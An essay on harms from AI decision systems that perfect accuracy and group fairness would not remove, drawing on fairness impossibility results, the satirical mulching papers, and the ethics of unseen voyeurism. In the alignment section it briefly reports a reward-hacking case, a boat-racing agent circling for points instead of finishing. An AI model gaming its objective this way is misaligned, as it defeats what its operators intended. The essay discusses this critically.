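# Harms from AI systems that perfect accuracy and fairness cannot remove

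## What perfect accuracy and fairness would mean

Banks, courts, employers and police forces use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to sort people, for example by predicting who will repay a loan or turn up for trial, or by checking whose face matches a photograph on a watchlist. Most criticism of these systems is either that they get too many cases wrong or that their mistakes and refusals fall more heavily on some groups than on others. Algorithmic fairness, a research field a little over a decade old, deals mainly with the second criticism. Researchers in the neighbouring field of AI alignment try to make systems, especially very capable ones, do what people want.

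Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, sorted 6,442 conference papers into work on AI safety and work on AI ethics, and found that 83.1% of collaborations between authors were within the same field. According to them, safety researchers see alignment as a problem of control, while ethics researchers see it as one of justice. In both fields, though, technical researchers decide what a system should output, measure how far it falls short, and try to close the gap. If they closed it completely, would anyone still have grounds for complaint?

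### Holding the purpose fixed

One way to identify the harms that accuracy and fairness cannot remove is to imagine that a system makes no errors and shows no disparity between groups on the chosen measure of fairness, while its owner's purpose in running it and the power this gives the owner over other people stay the same. Any harm that remains is residual harm, which better engineering of the same system for the same task cannot remove.

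To isolate the effect of perfect accuracy and fairness, we have to hold fixed both the system's purpose and who has power over it. If the purpose could vary, someone could answer any objection to a camera network by imagining the cameras looking for lost children, without learning what accuracy achieves. Power must stay fixed too, because giving residents a veto over the cameras changes an institution and leaves the software unchanged.

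The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan applies half of this test in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025). He imagines that investigators had found no racial disparities in COMPAS, a US score for the risk of reoffending that became notorious for them, and asks whether its use would then be just. He gives no verdict, but points out that an old dispute over jailing people for what they might do would remain. Removing the errors as well, as the full test does, might strengthen some objections. The legal scholar Ben Eidelson told the Copenhagen Workshop on Algorithmic Fairness (2020) that certain concerns about prediction gain force in proportion to accuracy. His example is a procedure that correctly identifies merit in a society where merit itself is unjustly distributed.

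The test separates objections that a better system would answer from those it would not, and it does not depend on anyone building a perfect system. Such a system may never exist. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) supports this view with formal results showing that some disparities arise from intrinsic uncertainty, finite samples or the limits of a class of models, and that more data or better optimisation cannot always remove them. An objection that would apply even to a perfect system also applies to the flawed systems on sale today, in addition to any objections to their errors.

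Perfect accuracy is easier to assume for some systems than for others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* distinguishes systems that report a present fact, such as whether the person holding a phone is its owner, from systems that predict. A report is right or wrong when the system makes it. A predicted reoffending risk of 0.7 can be accurate in the sense that seven in ten of the people who receive that score go on to reoffend, even though it doesn't settle whether any one of them will. Perfect prediction is a much stronger assumption, because every person must receive a 0 or a 1 and every prediction must come true. Readers who doubt that human choices are predictable in this way can treat the assumption as a concession to the system's defenders.

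### Errors, and what it means to share them equally

A yes-or-no system flags people it classifies as having a trait. Comparing its answers with the truth sorts people into four groups. A true positive is a person with the trait whom the system flags, and a false positive is a person without the trait whom it flags. A false negative is a person with the trait whom it does not flag, and a true negative is a person without the trait whom it does not flag. Accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct.

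Accuracy alone doesn't show who bears the mistakes, so researchers use rates with narrower denominators. The false positive rate (FPR) is the number of false positives divided by the number of people who lack the trait. The false negative rate (FNR) is the number of false negatives divided by the number of people who have it. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who have the trait. The denominators are easy to mix up. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides false positives by everyone flagged, which gives one minus the PPV instead of the FPR.

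A group fairness criterion requires one such quantity to be equal across groups. Equal error rates means the same FPR and FNR in each group, so that an innocent person's chance of being flagged does not depend on their group. Equal predictive value, or predictive parity, means the same PPV, so that a flag is equally strong evidence in every group. Demographic parity ignores errors and requires the system to flag the same share of each group. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (Buyl and De Bie, 2022) cites a survey that had counted 20 fairness definitions by 2018 for yes-or-no classification alone.

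Can one system satisfy them all? The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova gave the standard answer with one line of algebra. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that within any group

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

where p is the base rate, meaning the share of the group that has the trait. The identity follows from counting. In a group of N people, Np have the trait, and the system catches Np × (1−FNR) of them. Those are the true positives. If a share PPV of all flags is correct, there are (1−PPV)/PPV false positives for every true one. Multiply the two to get the number of false positives, divide by the N(1−p) people who lack the trait, and the formula appears. Its consequence is awkward. If two groups have different base rates, and an imperfect system has the same PPV in both, then its FPR and FNR cannot both match across the groups.

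Suppose 400 of the 1,000 people in group A have the trait a system is meant to detect, and 200 of the 1,000 people in group B do. An imperfect system flags three-quarters of the people with the trait in each group, and three-quarters of its flags are correct. A perfect system flags exactly the people who have the trait.

| | Group A (base rate 40%) | Group B (base rate 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Imperfect system: people flagged | 400 (100 wrongly) | 200 (50 wrongly) |
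| PPV | 75% | 75% |
| FNR | 25% | 25% |
| FPR | 100 of 600, or 16.7% | 50 of 800, or 6.25% |
| Perfect system: people flagged | 400 (none wrongly) | 200 (none wrongly) |
| PPV | 100% | 100% |
| FNR | 0% | 0% |
| FPR | 0% | 0% |

With the imperfect system, a person who lacks the trait is more than twice as likely to be falsely flagged in group A as in group B, even though a flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups. With the perfect system, the PPV is 1, so the middle term of the identity is zero and the FPR is zero whatever the base rate. The perfect system meets every error-based fairness criterion at once because it makes no errors.

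Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a parallel result for scores that express probabilities. They set three conditions. Within each group, three in ten of the people who receive a score of 0.3 must have the trait, and likewise for every other score. People who have the trait must receive the same average score in both groups, and so must people who lack it. All three conditions can hold together only if the available data determine every case with certainty or the trait is equally common in both groups. Scores can come close to meeting the conditions only when one of these situations is close to holding. The result applies whether software or a person assigns the scores. Later writers usually cite it as an impossibility theorem, but the first exception matters more here because it shows that perfect accuracy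 removes the conflict.

The perfect system in the example still fails demographic parity because it flags 40% of group A and 20% of group B. Making those rates equal would introduce errors. Flagging 300 people in each group would miss at least 100 people in A who have the trait and flag at least 100 in B who lack it. No other common rate brings the total below 200 mistakes. Chouldechova thought demographic parity well suited to hiring and admissions but hard to justify for predicting crime, and set it aside.

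The most generous form of the test therefore also assumes equal base rates, so that the perfect system meets demographic parity along with everything else. This assumption sets aside some real harms, because unequal base rates are sometimes the injustice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a lender whose correct data show that Black applicants have less wealth on average because of past discrimination. By acting on those data, the lender may compound the earlier injustice. This complaint still holds when the system makes no errors, but not when base rates are equal. It is also about how one group fares against another, which is a central concern of fairness research. The harder cases are those in which every group fares the same and something is still wrong.

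Buyl and De Bie describe how a system can treat men and women equally on average, and darker-skinned and lighter-skinned people equally on average, while darker-skinned women do badly. An error-free system would also avoid this problem, because it makes no errors in any subgroup, however small.

### The record and the thing that matters

Researchers measure accuracy against recorded labels rather than the truth itself, and those labels can be wrong. Chouldechova notes that she wanted to know whether people reoffended, but her data showed only whether the authorities caught them. In the figures she cites, US police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. A system could match such records in every case and still be wrong about many people. If police watch one neighbourhood more closely than another, the system's errors would also fall unevenly between them, and the fairness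 statistics would not reveal it.

The test should also grant the defenders that the record is true. Even a true record may be a record of the wrong thing. Fazelpour and Danks (2021), in *Algorithmic bias*, use the example of a university that wants to predict "student success". It might choose to predict grades, the respect of fellow students, or salary after graduation. Even the choice between first-year and second-year grades matters. If minority students face extra difficulties in their first year, a model that predicts first-year grades perfectly will rank them lower than one that predicts second-year grades perfectly. Since neither model makes mistakes, their error rates give no reason to choose one over the other. The choice of target is part of the system's purpose, which the test holds fixed, so harm from a badly chosen target counts as residual.

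Economists have used this to criticise the fairness criteria. *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Kasy and Abebe, 2020) models a decision-maker who picks people for their "merit", defined as whatever the decision-maker cares about, such as a worker's productivity. It shows that if merit is perfectly predictable and an employer simply maximises profit, the hiring decisions automatically satisfy predictive parity. A later review, *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality* (Kasy, 2024), argues that most definitions of algorithmic bias amount to deviation from profit maximisation. The mathematics is close to trivial. It implies that predictive parity cannot be used to criticise a goal, though it does not show that profit is a bad reason to hire someone. Kasy and Abebe would also ask how an algorithm changes inequality in the wider population and who gets to choose its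 objective.

### What the fairness frame leaves out

Buyl and De Bie list eight inherent limits of fairness methods. Assuming a perfect system removes several of them, including missing ground truth and biases that nobody thought to look for. But checking that even a perfect system treats groups equally requires knowing who belongs to which group. An auditor who wants to compare error rates by sexual orientation needs records of people's sexual orientation, and exposure would seriously harm some of those people.

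A deeper limit is that every group fairness criterion is comparative. The philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished comparative justice, where what a person is due depends on how others fare, from non-comparative justice, where it does not. Fazelpour and Danks note that an algorithm can also make everyone worse off. A system that did so evenly would pass each of the criteria above. Julia Powles and Helen Nissenbaum make the related argument that effort spent on removing bias diverts attention from whether to build a system at all.

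The test separates arguments for rights of explanation and appeal that depend on error from those that do not. Narayanan finds that many scandals over automated decisions stem mainly from missing procedures, as when agencies accused people of welfare fraud on flawed data and gave them no way to appeal. Appeals are valuable partly because they catch mistakes, and that reason disappears if there are none. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes arguments that would still apply. One is that respect for people requires telling them which factors decided their case. Another is that people need to know how institutions will judge them so that they can plan their lives. A perfect system would still fail on both counts if its reasons were secret. Whether that failure is a serious harm is debatable and presumably depends on the stakes, which are higher in ranking prisoners than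 in recommending films.

### Aligned with whom, and with what

"Alignment" is at least as broad a term as "fairness". Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, considers what a system might align with. The first candidate is instructions, but a system that follows them literally can produce bad results. For example, one trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game circled endlessly for points and never finished the race. Intentions are better, though a person can intend something misinformed or cruel. The preferences people reveal by their behaviour include addictions and malice, and people who have had very little often learn to want very little. The preferences they would have if they were rational and well informed can still be harmful. A system could instead serve a person's interests, meaning what is objectively good for them, but theft may be in somebody's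 interest. The last candidate is values, which would have the system do what it morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines it. Gabriel then asks which values the system should follow and who has the right to choose them.

Narrow alignment is near the top of that list, and broad alignment is at the bottom. A narrowly aligned system reliably does the task its operator set, as the operator meant it, without error or bias. A broadly aligned system acts as sound moral and political values require, including in its choice of tasks. Gabriel's distinction between "minimalist" and "maximalist" alignment is different, since even his minimalist version ties a system to some plausible scheme of human values.

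The word "operator" matters because many systems in public use affect people who do not operate them. Gabriel mostly considers one person and one system, where the person who gives the orders is also the person the system serves. But a driver who passes a police camera gave it no instructions. The camera may be perfectly aligned with its operator's intentions, while hers have no bearing on what it does.

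### Harms, wrongs and powers

On the usual philosophical definition, stated in *Harm* (Hanna, 2015), an event harms a person overall if that person would have been better off had it not occurred. A wrong is the violation of a duty owed to someone, and either can occur without the other. In an example philosophers of law often use, a stranger lets himself into a house while the owner is at work, naps in the bed and leaves no trace. The owner is no worse off, but the stranger has wronged him. Conversely, a baker who opens a better shop across the street from an existing bakery harms its owner but wrongs nobody. Whether an event counts as a harm also depends on what would have happened otherwise. If a human clerk would have refused the same loan, a machine that refuses it has made the applicant no worse off, and any remaining complaint has to be about a wrong.

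Interference means blocking, penalising or manipulating another person's choice. In the republican theory of freedom, which the philosopher Philip Pettit revived, a person is dominated when someone else has the power to interfere with them and they have no control over that power, even if it is never used. A tenant whose landlord can evict her at will, but never does, suffers no interference. Republicans hold that she is still unfree, while their critics reply that an eviction that never happens takes nothing from her. The distinction between interference and domination matters here because accuracy and fairness are properties of a system's outputs, and an unused power produces no outputs and so has no error rate.

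### How the answer can be rigged

This argument depends on defining the terms more narrowly than people ordinarily do. In *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (2026), a study of how people weigh trade-offs in automated decisions, participants included accuracy, privacy and security in their idea of fairness. One said that a lender should keep applicants' demographic details private "so they have a fair chance at obtaining the loan". That usage is sensible, but if fairness includes privacy, then a perfectly fair system cannot violate privacy, by definition. Broad definitions of alignment create the same problem. Roytburg and Miller hold that a truly safe system must also be just, and Gabriel's maximally aligned AI does what it ought to do. Such a system could leave no moral complaint, because its definition already rules out every possible complaint.

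One can object that using the narrow senses rigs the result the other way, since hardly any researcher believes that equal error rates are all that ethics requires. Chouldechova wrote that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. But the narrow senses still matter when people buy and install these systems. Narayanan reports that bias audits have become standard practice in automated hiring and that vendors use them as a selling point. As far as he knows, no vendor has let outsiders audit whether its products predict job performance at all. An employer who treats a clean bias audit as permission to deploy is relying on the narrow sense of fairness, whatever the metric's designers intended.

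## A fair machine for killing the old: two satirical papers

An employer who deploys a system because it passed a bias audit has checked how the system does its task, but not whether anyone should do that task. Two satirical papers describe a machine whose task obviously should not be done. In *A Mulching Proposal*, Keyes, Hutson and Durbin (2019) pose as researchers auditing a system that selects elderly people and turns them into food. They write it up deadpan as a case study in ethical design, in the tradition of Jonathan Swift's 1729 proposal that the rich should eat the infants of the Irish poor.

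### The audit

The fictional company, Logan-Nolan Industries, starts with volunteers. It pays their families, turns the volunteers into a nutrient slurry ("mulching") and sells the result as substitutes for hash browns, bananas and butter. When volunteers run short, the company uses an algorithm to search social media and communications data for people with few social ties, and a computer vision system to pick out those who look older than 60 in photographs. Drones then seize these people and carry them to a processing centre. Focus groups dislike the plan, so the company calls in the researchers.

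They apply the fairness, accountability and transparency framework. In their summary, an ethical system is free of biases that produce discriminatory outcomes, answers to the people subject to it, and is open about how and why it reaches decisions.

To check fairness, they run the system on 900 images of employees and relatives, whose consent the company obtained through employment contracts. The system selects 44.6% of white cisgender (non-transgender) men and a smaller share of every other group. The auditors find this disparity unacceptable, so the engineers add photographs and data from 3,000 more potential victims, particularly women, transgender people and people of colour.

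| Group | Selected before the fix | Selected after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| White cisgender men | 44.6% | 44.6% |
| White cisgender women | 33.3% | 43.3% |
| African-American cisgender men | 26.9% | 46.9% |
| Latino cisgender men | 16.9% | 56.9% |
| Native American transgender women | 0.8% | 48.8% |
| Hawaiian and Pacific Islander non-binary people | 0.7% | 47.0% |
| Simple average of all 30 groups | 9.0% | 49.6% |

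The rate for white cisgender men stays the same and the rate for every other group rises, so the system has become fairer by selecting more people. Every non-white group ends up with a higher rate than white cisgender men, though the gaps are now small enough for the auditors to call the results far fairer.

The auditors' tables give the share of each group that the system selects, so the audit checks demographic parity, not the false positives and false negatives the auditors say they are comparing. The engineers could have met that criterion as well by lowering every group's rate to 0.7% as by raising the rates. Switching the machine off would have given every group a rate of exactly zero, which is closer parity than the retrained model achieves. The fairness check gives no reason to prefer switching it off to killing half of the people tested.

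To the auditors, accountability means that people can get failures and inaccuracies addressed. The drone now tells people that the system has selected them and gives them ten seconds to object. Anyone who objects speaks to a human operator, called a "death doula", who considers whether the algorithm overlooked something about their age or usefulness to society and then confirms or reverses the decision. Afterwards, the company sends the relatives the serial numbers of the products that contain the victim and gives them 30 days to appeal. Because it cannot restore the dead, it offers a comparable elderly person at a discount. All these appeals are about misclassification, so a friendless 80-year-old woman whom the system classified correctly has no grounds for one, and no appeal could succeed if the system classified everyone correctly.

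For transparency, the drone lists the variables behind each decision, including how many birthday cards the person received. People who narrowly escape selection receive a letter with the same details. Signs mark areas under "24-hour mulching consideration", and a public website lets anyone upload a photograph and see the system's decision. The company is pleased because the letters work as advertising and the website collects more data.

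The auditors treat consent as a matter of putting up signs and never propose going back to volunteers, which would have removed the drones without changing the model. Near the end, Keyes and colleagues raise the obvious objections to their own audit. The trouble, they suggest, may be that "they're making people into sausage". Their audit treats the morality of the system as a problem of implementation and ignores whether murdering the elderly is wrong in principle.

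### Consulting 32 communities

*Slurry-as-a-Service* (Hong, Eiger and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the 2019 paper, considers whether it would help to ask people about their values first. It parodies pluralistic alignment, which means training a model to reflect the values of many groups.

The real research responds to a real problem, which Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) describe in *Modular Pluralism*. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, often learn an averaged human preference and represent particular cultures and communities poorly. The paper aims to support three kinds of pluralism. An "Overton" response covers the range of reasonable views on a question, a steerable model takes on the perspective of a chosen group, and a distributional model gives answers in the same proportions as a population would. To study how preferences vary, Zhang, Milli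 and colleagues (2026) recruited representative samples in five countries, 15,000 people in all, for *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*.

The parody's product, ValueMulch, takes as input a community, the demographic attributes of every member, and a number T. It outputs a set of T members to mulch and a written justification. Since T is an input, the community's values can change who is chosen but not how many.

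The company first fine-tunes a language model to imitate curated mulching decisions. It then uses preference optimisation to adjust the model towards the outputs that community feedback favours. Finally, it prompts the model with a "constitution", a written statement of the community's morals. Customers can pick a ready-made constitution such as "Dignity-First Mulching" or upload a sacred text. On the top plan, software infers the constitution from surveillance and purchase records.

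The company gets personal data from brokers and uses a language model to fill in what is missing. It treats low income or a poor credit score as a sign that a community finds a group undesirable. To learn what communities want, it surveys places where mulching is already common, discards complaints as outliers and replaces them with machine-generated responses. It ends up with 10,378 entries from 32 communities.

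The main mock result compares the rate at which ValueMulch kills members of a group with the rate the community prefers. Across three communities and six groups, including immigrants, disabled people and dissidents, the difference is never more than 0.04. For dissidents in one community it is 0.00. If a community wants 30% of its dissidents dead, a system that kills 30% has an error of zero, and one that spares them all has an error of 0.30. Switching the machine off could therefore be the worst option on this measure, although it would have passed the 2019 audit.

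The model also adapts its justifications, describing mulching as a return to nature where people honour the old and as a sensible use of resources where people consider them a burden. One satisfied resident says, "At least we get a say in how the AI decides to kill". The safety benchmark has 4,000 scenarios and checks, among other things, whether the model cites the correct section of the constitution while mulching. Hong and colleagues remark that the benchmark does not measure moral correctness but is widely used. Residents can opt out by paying a monthly fee, by scoring high enough for social utility or, in some places, by proving protected status.

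In a footnote written out of character, Hong and colleagues say they do not think all alignment work is evil. They claim that treating the design of values as a technical problem may not be enough if it enables systems to do harm.

### When fixing bias extends a system

Powles and Nissenbaum had already made the underlying argument in earnest in their December 2018 essay, *The Seductive Diversion of ‘Solving’ Bias in Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that computational fixes divert attention from whether to build a system and obscure the social causes of bias. They add that a successful fix can itself do harm. If a face recognition system works badly on women of colour because its training data contain too few of them, adding their faces corrects the bias but also helps to perfect a surveillance tool. Logan-Nolan's engineers do much the same with their 3,000 extra victims.

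Powles and Nissenbaum think that admitting to bias can help a company. If everyone assumes that AI will spread regardless, bias becomes one more side effect of innovation to manage, like job losses. The company can then announce each relative gain in fairness as a victory, even if it has only changed who is harmed.

Hassein (2017), a Black programmer who wanted to abolish police and prisons, had already made the claim about faces in *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition*. Researchers at Georgetown University had found that half of American adults were in a police face recognition database, and Baltimore police had used the technology to identify people who took part in the uprising after Freddie Gray's death. Hassein saw no reason to help the state recognise Black people more reliably, and suggested demanding a ban on police use of the technology. Dancy and Saucier (2021), in *AI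 and Blackness*, likewise argue that making these systems fairer may only worsen the routine surveillance of Black people.

The Daily Beast's 2019 opinion essay *Bots Are Terrible at Recognizing Black Faces. Let's Keep it That Way* rejects the usual argument that better recognition would mean fewer wrongful arrests. It argues that US police already arrest Black people for "fitting the description", so a more precise tool would not reform them. This seems too hasty, because fewer false matches would protect innocent people, especially in the groups the system misidentifies most. But a system that missed fewer people would also make surveillance more complete, and in a case like Baltimore it would have found more of the participants. Which effect matters more depends on whom the police put on the list and what they do after a correct match. Perfect accuracy would end false matches and let the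 police find everyone on the list whom a camera sees.

The evidence that work on bias holds back deeper reform is weaker. Narayanan, who is sympathetic to the idea, concedes that it is hard to test empirically, and some of his examples count against it. Amazon, for example, scrapped a tool for screening CVs after finding that it was biased by gender. According to Science Friday's *Protests Shine Light On Facial Recognition Tech Problems* (2020), IBM, Amazon and Microsoft all publicly distanced themselves from police face recognition in June of that year. It is hard to say how much research on bias contributed to this, as opposed to the protests then under way.

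In *The Second Wave of Algorithmic Accountability* (LPE Project), the legal scholar Frank Pasquale describes a first wave of research on improving existing systems and a second on whether to use them at all. He considers the two largely complementary, because critics who slow deployment give reformers time to fix the systems. But he expects a clash over face databases, since reformers may want to add more minority faces and critics will resist.

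Someone who cannot stop a bad system may still have good reason to make it less harmful. Sharlyn Grace, an Illinois lawyer and organiser whose views appear in Prospect, sets a stricter standard for prisons, which is that reformers who cannot yet end the system should shrink it as much as possible. Cutting the selection rate of white cisgender men to that of the least-selected group would have met this standard, but the fix in the satire lowers nobody's risk.

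### Objections to the satire

The mulching machine refutes the claim that any fair, accountable and transparent system is ethical, but a single counterexample cannot show how many real systems have a bad purpose, or how bad those purposes are. Nobody needs an audit to see that killing old people for food is wrong. Most disputed systems have purposes that many people accept, such as finding welfare fraud or filling jobs, and in those cases errors and their distribution may be most of what is wrong. The example is perhaps most useful for checking arguments. If someone defends a real system by pointing to equal selection rates and an appeals process, the same defence would work for mulching, so it does not address whether the system's purpose is acceptable.

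A second complaint is that the parody of pluralistic alignment is unfair, because its company fabricates survey responses and serious researchers do not treat a community's preferences as the last word. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ask how to balance expert and user judgments to secure both safety and fair representation. They found that preserving disagreement among the people who rate a model's outputs reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did.

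A broadly aligned system, one that acts on sound moral values, would also refuse to mulch anyone, so the satire applies only to narrower kinds of alignment. But the refusal has to come from a standard that neither the operator nor the majority can override. A model that takes its values from its customers will refuse only if they disapprove of mulching, and a company that sells mulching has little reason to let them disapprove. Hong and colleagues joke that a faithful model might produce anti-mulching outcomes, "which we never want", in a community opposed to mulching.

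The satire is also an outdated portrait of fairness research, if it was ever accurate. In *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of a standard textbook on fairness, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) argue that legitimacy comes before other questions of fairness. Legitimacy here means whether it is morally justifiable to use automated methods at all in a given situation. They say that if an institution is unjust at its core, arguing about how it distributes benefits and burdens achieves nothing useful and may even help to keep it going. In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) similarly separate whether a system should have power over people from how it should use that power.

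The satire resembles what happens in practice. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan say that advocates often criticise an illegitimate system for its disparities because that argument is easier to make. Firms can then equalise the outcomes relatively easily and keep using the system. In the satire, every check in the 2019 audit could give a perfect result without anyone asking whether the company should be mulching people.

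### The person selected

ValueMulch would still do harm if its surveys were honest. Suppose 900 people in a community of 1,000 want the system to mulch the 100 loneliest pensioners, who all object. A perfect model of the community's preferences would record the objections accurately, find a majority of nine to one, and select all 100. Matching the distribution of opinion more closely would not protect the pensioners, because they are a small minority in a decision about their own lives.

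Rubel, Castro and Pham take a different approach in *Algorithms and Autonomy* (2021). An action passes their Reasonable Endorsement Test only if it fits principles that everyone subject to it could reasonably endorse. The pensioners could not reasonably endorse a principle that lets their neighbours eat them, however many neighbours vote for it. The test does not give everyone a veto over decisions they dislike. A burglar may hate prison and still have no reasonable objection to a principle that punishes burglary. Much therefore depends on what counts as reasonable, which is easy to judge for mulching but much harder for a system that ranks job applicants or looks for benefit fraud.

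## The motel owner who watched his guests unseen

The mulching machine kills the pensioners it selects, so we can see what is wrong without a theory of harm. Secret watching is harder to assess, because the people watched may never notice any difference. Gerald Foos, who owned the Manor House Motel in Aurora, Colorado, claimed to have watched his guests through the ceiling from the 1960s to the 1990s. The journalist Gay Talese told his story in 2016, first in *The New Yorker* and then in a book, *The Voyeur's Motel*. Foos insisted that he had harmed nobody, because his guests didn't know he was watching.

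### The attic

According to Shafer's review *Gay Talese on Voyeurism* (2016), Foos installed 6-by-14-inch grates in the ceilings of a dozen of the motel's 21 rooms. He watched from a carpeted attic, where, as The New Republic reports, he masturbated and took notes for a manuscript he called "The Voyeur's Journal". He considered himself a pioneering sex researcher. In January 1980 he wrote to Talese, who was about to publish a study of American sexual habits. Talese visited and joined him in the attic to watch a couple. Foos sent him the journal in sections over the following years, but did not let Talese name him in print until 2013.

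Much of this may be untrue. The journal describes Foos watching guests in 1966, but he bought the motel in 1969, as Critics at Large (2016) notes. Property records show that he sold it in 1980 and got it back in 1988, according to the Associated Press' *Gay Talese won't promote new book amid credibility questions*. Talese disavowed the book when a reporter confronted him with this gap in ownership, then withdrew the disavowal a day later. These doubts matter little for the question of harm, because we can still ask whether a watcher who did what Foos says he did would have harmed his guests.

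The philosopher Boonin (2017) reports that Foos repeatedly called his behaviour "harmless" because his "guests were unaware of it". Even by Foos's own account, this defence doesn't cover everything he did. He wrote that in November 1977 he saw a guest selling drugs to children, slipped into the room and flushed the drugs. That night he watched the man accuse his girlfriend of stealing them and strangle her, and did nothing. (Nobody has found a record of this murder, though the Washington Post found a similar one from about the same time in a hotel ten miles away.) Foos also let Talese watch guests and sold the rights to his journal, so former guests could in principle recognise themselves in a book. WAMC's *Gay Talese Stays Too Long at the Voyeur's Motel* (2016) calls this revelation a second blow, and criticises Talese for never contacting the guests, although Foos had given him names and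 addresses.

*Privacy and perfect voyeurism* (Doyle, 2009) uses the term "perfect voyeurism" for covert watching or listening that nobody discovers or publicises. To test the defence properly, we can also suppose that the watcher never acts on what he sees. Accuracy and group fairness do not help the guests here. Foos was not classifying them, so he had no error rate to improve. Assigning the twelve rooms by lottery would have exposed every group equally, but it would not have answered any guest's objection.

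### Does the guest lose anything?

On an experience-based theory of harm, an act harms people only if it makes their experience worse. The motel guests noticed nothing, so the theory implies that perfect voyeurism did them no harm. Richard Posner, a judge and legal scholar, comes close to this view in *Privacy, Surveillance, and Law* (2008). He imagines that a stranger in a remote country sees secretly taken nude photographs of a woman and then destroys them. He thinks this would not harm her "in any practical sense". If she found out, he thinks her distress would be a real harm even though it seems to have no rational basis, like nightmares after a horror film.

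The theory that the harm begins with discovery oddly implies that Talese protected the guests by keeping quiet for decades, and that anyone who had told them the truth would have been the one to hurt them. It also implies that a voyeur could avoid harming anyone by hiding better. Lowry Pressly argues in an essay for The Point that people who discover a betrayal are hurt because someone betrayed them, not because someone told them about it. If the feeling of violation were the whole harm, they would feel violated only because they felt violated. Boonin also sees a problem with the adage that what you don't know can't hurt you.

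The betrayal argument seems right about the distress, but it proves less than Pressly wants. It shows that something was already wrong before the guests found out, but not that their lives had gone worse. People can reasonably be distressed by a wrong that left them no worse off, as when a woman learns that a stranger napped in her bed.

The usual definition of harm compares the guest's life with how it would otherwise have gone, and the result depends on what welfare consists of. If it consists only of experiences, a night with Foos in the attic is as good for the guest as the same night without him. If welfare also includes getting what one wants, a guest who wanted to be alone with her husband is worse off with Foos there, though she will never know it. A theory of this second kind has to exclude some desires. The philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out that if you meet a stranger on a train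 and hope she recovers from an illness, her recovery years later does not make your life better. The usual limit is to count only desires about one's own life, and a wish not to be watched in bed presumably still qualifies.

As Tunick (2015) explains in *Balancing Privacy and Free Speech*, Joel Feinberg held that one person harms another only by culpably setting back, without consent, an interest that the other has a right to. A bee sting is therefore not a harm, and neither is unrequited love. Foos acted culpably and without consent, so on this view, whether he harmed his guests depends on whether they had a right that he not watch them. But then the harm can't justify the right, because we can't find the harm without first assuming the right. Tunick considers a case in which a malicious person uploads a video of someone in an embarrassing situation, without a name, and nobody else ever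 views it. He doubts that this harms the subject in Feinberg's sense, but maintains that it takes something of value.

Pressly tries to explain what an unseen watcher takes from the person watched. He imagines a hacker who monitors your computer, tells nobody and does nothing with what she learns. He argues that being watched changes a person, though it wouldn't change an object such as a crow's skull on a desk, because who we are depends partly on how others see us. If you keep a passion for graffiti secret, you can still be someone with no interest in it to everyone else. Once the hacker knows, you can no longer be that person to her. Your reputation is unaffected, but she has made you a little more fixed by removing a possibility. On his account, exposure to the whole world is worse than exposure to one hacker, but only in degree. Pressly is unsure whether the loss ends when the hacker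 forgets or dies.

This describes something people care about, having some say over who they are to others, but I think it claims too much as an account of harm. A neighbour who happens to see you buying spray paint fixes you in her mind just as firmly as the hacker does, and it would be strange to say she has harmed you. Pressly at first says consent is not the real issue, but concedes near the end that permission may be essential. If it is, the complaint seems to be more about a wrong, something the hacker had no business doing, than about a loss caused by her knowing.

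### Wrong without harm

Stanley Benn's 1971 essay *Privacy, Freedom and Respect for Persons* makes the classic argument that secretly watching people wrongs them. People decide what to do based on what they believe about their situation. A couple may undress, quarrel or confide in each other because they believe they are alone. A hidden watcher makes that belief false and keeps them from finding out, so they put on a show for a stranger without knowing it. For Benn, this fails to respect them as people who make their own choices, even if nothing bad follows. Tunick classes it as a violation of dignity that may cause no actual harm.

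Many harmless acts leave people with false beliefs, though. Few would call it a serious wrong when a host hides his boredom and lets his guests keep talking. Foos's case is presumably different because his guests were paying for a private room. Benn's argument is also more an objection to the secrecy than to the watching. If Foos had put a sign on the front desk saying that the owner might look into any room, guests who stayed would have acted on true beliefs, but a driver who arrived at midnight with nowhere else to sleep could still have objected.

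Doyle rejects Benn's argument, and those of Daniel Nathan and James Moor, and concludes that there is nothing wrong with perfect voyeurism. He thinks voyeurism can do grave harm when someone detects or publicises it, and that to that extent it deserves severe punishment. His view is less permissive than it sounds, because a voyeur cannot know in advance that his watching will stay perfect, any more than a drunk driver can know that he will get home without hitting anyone. Foos's watching did not stay perfect, because he publicised it himself. But risk cannot explain why voyeurism would be wrong if we stipulate that no one ever finds out. Most people still think the watcher does wrong in that case, and Doyle has to explain this as a stubborn intuition.

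In *The Boundaries of Privacy Harm*, the legal scholar Ryan Calo (2010) suggests that the intuition comes from confusing two perspectives. The victim in the story is unaware of the watching and suffers nothing, but we know about it and feel embarrassed on her behalf. He asks us to imagine an inventor with a telescope that lets her watch creatures on a distant planet, whom she can never affect. She sees as much of their private lives as any Peeping Tom, but this does not trouble Calo.

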